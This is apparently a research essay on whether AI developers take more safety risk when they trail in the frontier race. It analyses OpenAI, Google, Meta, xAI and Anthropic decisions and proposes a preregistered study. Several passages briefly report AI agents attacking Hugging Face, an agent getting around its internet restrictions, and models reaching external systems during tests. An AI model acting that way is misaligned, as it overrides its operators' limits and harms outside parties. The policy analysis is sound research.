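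If trailing caused that haste, Google should have become more careful as it caught up. Yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which briefly took it to the top of ECI, without the usual safety document. We can't conclude that position had no effect, because overruling a warning and publishing a safety document late are different outcomes, and the merger with DeepMind had changed the company in between.

OpenAI's case is harder to reconcile with the claim. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI led ECI almost continuously that year and had just agreed to raise $40 billion, so a lack of money doesn't explain the change. Pressure from close followers might explain it, since DeepSeek and Google had both recently released strong models. But OpenAI said it had made its testing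 more efficient, partly through automation. The comparison with GPT-4 is also unfair, because OpenAI tested that model before it had any close rival.

Meta had fallen further behind than any other large American developer by the time it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark. Its early outside testing of Muse Spark and its decision to keep the model closed count against the claim that trailing developers take more safety risk, although new leadership and California's new safety law could both have contributed, and Meta may also have closed the model for commercial reasons. Mark Zuckerberg later said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, which gave him a reason to emphasize Meta's caution.

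Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses in 2026 better than position does. OpenAI paused in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it was slightly behind Anthropic on released models. The Press Trust of India reported that another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI paused again, this time as the leader. OpenAI's managers already had Astra in August, though, so they may have thought they were ahead both times. A coming share sale doesn't explain the dates of the pauses. In August the Business Times was describing OpenAI as heading for one, but that was true for months.

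Across the nine decisions, the year predicts caution better than the developer's position does. All three decisions from before 2026 look careless and all six from 2026 look careful, whether the developer was ahead or behind. Incidents, new laws and public concern affected every developer in 2026, and the month effect in a panel is meant to remove such shared influences. But the list isn't a fair sample, because companies publicize their pauses and reporters notice them. It also leaves out xAI, whose looser restrictions on Grok would add a careless decision by a developer that was behind.

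### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but until June offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. In the meantime it sold a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said in October that holding back the Mythos-class models had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

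Amodei said the reason was that stronger safeguards against cyberattacks weren't ready. He gave this explanation months later, in reply to a critic and five days before Anthropic filed to sell shares. Another possibility is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer a large new model to everyone. Users suspected at the time that the company was weakening Claude to save compute for Mythos, though Anthropic denied diverting resources. If Amodei is right, Anthropic gave up part of its lead for the sake of safety, but that doesn't show what it would do if it were behind.

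On 30 November, Amodei announced a second delay. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

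The decision was at least five weeks old by 30 November, if the delay is the one Anthropic disclosed in its share filing of 26 October. The filing said the company had "recently" put off pretraining for more than a month, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. A researcher who dated the decision to 30 November would match it with the wrong position in the race and the wrong causes. The midterm elections, which brought in a Democratic majority that wanted AI regulation, took place in early November. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and rumors that it had found a way to break encryption spread at the end of the month. These events came too late to cause the original delay, although they may have affected how Anthropic presented it.

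Anthropic's position in the race explains little here. The company was at or near the front in the autumn, and by some signs it had been losing ground. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that it struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. If losing ground makes a developer less careful, Anthropic should have hurried. It also knew the risk of waiting, since it warned investors that pauses in training could leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points.

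The coming share sale is a more serious rival explanation. In its filing, Anthropic gave the theft of weights and intellectual property as the reason for the delay, and a company about to sell shares has a financial reason to protect its property whether or not it cares about safety. In the essay, Amodei presented the delay as a matter of both alignment and security. Earlier incidents may also have led the company to raise its standards. Its models had reached external computer systems during tests, and it had responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments.

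Anyone coding these events for a panel also has to code several decisions separately. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Amodei's essay covers the delayed start of pretraining, a pause in the general release of new frontier models until safeguards against misuse improve, and an earlier limit on staff use of one model. A fourth measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on making its successors more capable. Meanwhile, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

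The essay also describes a change in staffing. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to work such as alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is a direct sign of more safety effort, but the share of technical staff moved can't be calculated without the total number.

### When the funding changes and the lag doesn't

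If funding rather than position determines how careful a developer is, its safety effort should change when its funding does, even if its lag stays the same. SpaceX's purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026 changed xAI's funding, but Grok 4.20 cut its lag from 10.1 months to 3.0 later that month. Comparing the releases just before and after the merger therefore can't separate the effect of funding from that of position.

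Two other releases match better on lag. xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, when it was independent, and Grok 4.5 in July 2026, when it was part of SpaceX. Its lag was about 7.1 months just before Grok 4.1 and 7.6 months just before Grok 4.5. Three months before each release, it was about 4.1 and 4.6 months, respectively. If the company tested Grok 4.5 much more or much less thoroughly than Grok 4.1, its lag is unlikely to be the reason.

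Funding still wouldn't be the only possible explanation for xAI's change. California's safety law took effect between the two releases, people used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. To account for the law's effect, a researcher could compare xAI's change with that of another developer under the same law whose funding stayed the same.

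Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026 is a weaker test than it looks because it changed little about the company's access to money or who controls it. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He also reads the filing as leaving the founders in charge through a special share. The listing did add outside shareholders, who can sue the company or sell their shares. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety.

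If such investors pushed for speed, a delay should have lowered the share price. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on the day of Amodei's essay. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global stock indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. The rise therefore can't show what investors thought of the delay. A better test will be whether Anthropic's next releases get as much testing as those it made before the listing when it was about as far behind.

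### What internal documents could show

*Process tracing* means following a single decision through dated records to find out which explanation fits. It doesn't need a large sample, because each explanation predicts different documents. For example, Altman's post of 17 January 2025 shows that OpenAI had planned o3-mini's release before R1 came out, which rules out R1 as the reason for the date.

| Explanation | A document it predicts | A document that would count against it |
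|---|---|---|
| Position | A testing plan that managers shortened after a rival's launch, with notes that name the rival | The same short plan, dated before the launch |
| An incident | An incident report that the decision memo cites | A decision from before anyone knew of the incident |
| Regulation | Legal advice about a deadline or a new duty | The same measure in countries and products that the rule doesn't cover |
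| A share sale | Messages to banks or lawyers about how investors would react | Board approval from before the company planned the sale |

Some documents are stronger evidence than others. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a developer's position in the race did or did not cause it to cut testing. Suppose also that the researcher has a 60% chance of finding a memo that gives a rival's launch as the reason if position was the cause, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Finding the memo raises the probability that position was the cause from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05), or 92%. Not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.95), or 30%, because managers often don't put such reasons in writing.

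The original training schedule would be the most useful record for studying Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see when pretraining starts. A false statement in a share filing carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something, but the only account of its reasons is its own. It would also help to know when Anthropic concluded that AI was dramatically speeding up its research. Constantin reports that Anthropic announced this conclusion some weeks before the essay. If the company reached it before postponing pretraining, its own written policy may have contributed to the delay.

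Outsiders are getting closer to such records. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access falls short of that promise, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. Still, it has produced some information about race position. According to his *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research referred to a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's managers therefore knew about a newer model that public rankings could not include.

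Public filings are poor evidence of how careful a developer is, because lawyers write them to limit liability. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risk factors and SpaceX's has 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, but that difference doesn't show that Anthropic is more careful.

### A design to register in advance

Four measures of position, five of safety effort and three choices of how long before a release to measure the lag give 60 possible tests. Even if position had no effect, about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such false positive would be 95%. The simplest correction divides 5% by 60, which requires a p-value below 0.08%. With seven developers, the smallest possible p-value is 1.6%, so no result could pass.

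The solution is *preregistration*, which means publishing one main test before the data exist. An outside team could carry out the following version without the developers' help.

| Choice | What the researcher registers |
|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, including any that later quit |
| Releases | Every model that raises its developer's ECI score by at least two points over three years |
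| Position | Lag in months by the strict look-up method, three months before release |
| Safety effort | The cost of getting the model to help with a fixed set of harmful tasks in its first week |
| Comparison | Each developer with itself, with effects for each half-year |
| Statistical test | A two-sided wild cluster bootstrap with 128 sign patterns |
| Smallest effect that matters | A 10% lower cost of attack for each additional month of lag |

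The design needs the two Chinese developers because the test could not reach significance with only five developers. Comparing each developer with itself removes stable differences between the Chinese and American companies, but it would not remove the effect of a new Chinese law. For open models, the testers would attack the version that the developer runs itself. The design uses half-year effects instead of month effects because a month effect would exactly fit the release in any month that had only one, so that month would contribute nothing.

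The remaining bias is that extra safety work delays a release and so adds to the developer's measured lag, which can make laggards look careful. The researcher should therefore repeat the analysis using the developer's lag on the day of its previous release, which later safety work can't change, and should state in the registration that a result counts against the claim only if both versions agree. The researcher can include other analyses, such as a test for whether risk-taking peaks at middling lags or for an effect of close followers, if they are labeled exploratory.

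The researcher must also say beforehand which results would support the claim and which would contradict it. A 15% fall in the cost of attack for each month of lag, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 25%, would support the claim. A fall of 8%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 4% rise, would be inconclusive because it is compatible with both no effect and a large one. A fall of 2%, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 3% rise, would count against the claim because it would rule out the 10% effect that the researcher had said would matter. A clear rise would also count against it, because it would mean that developers strengthen their safeguards as they fall behind.
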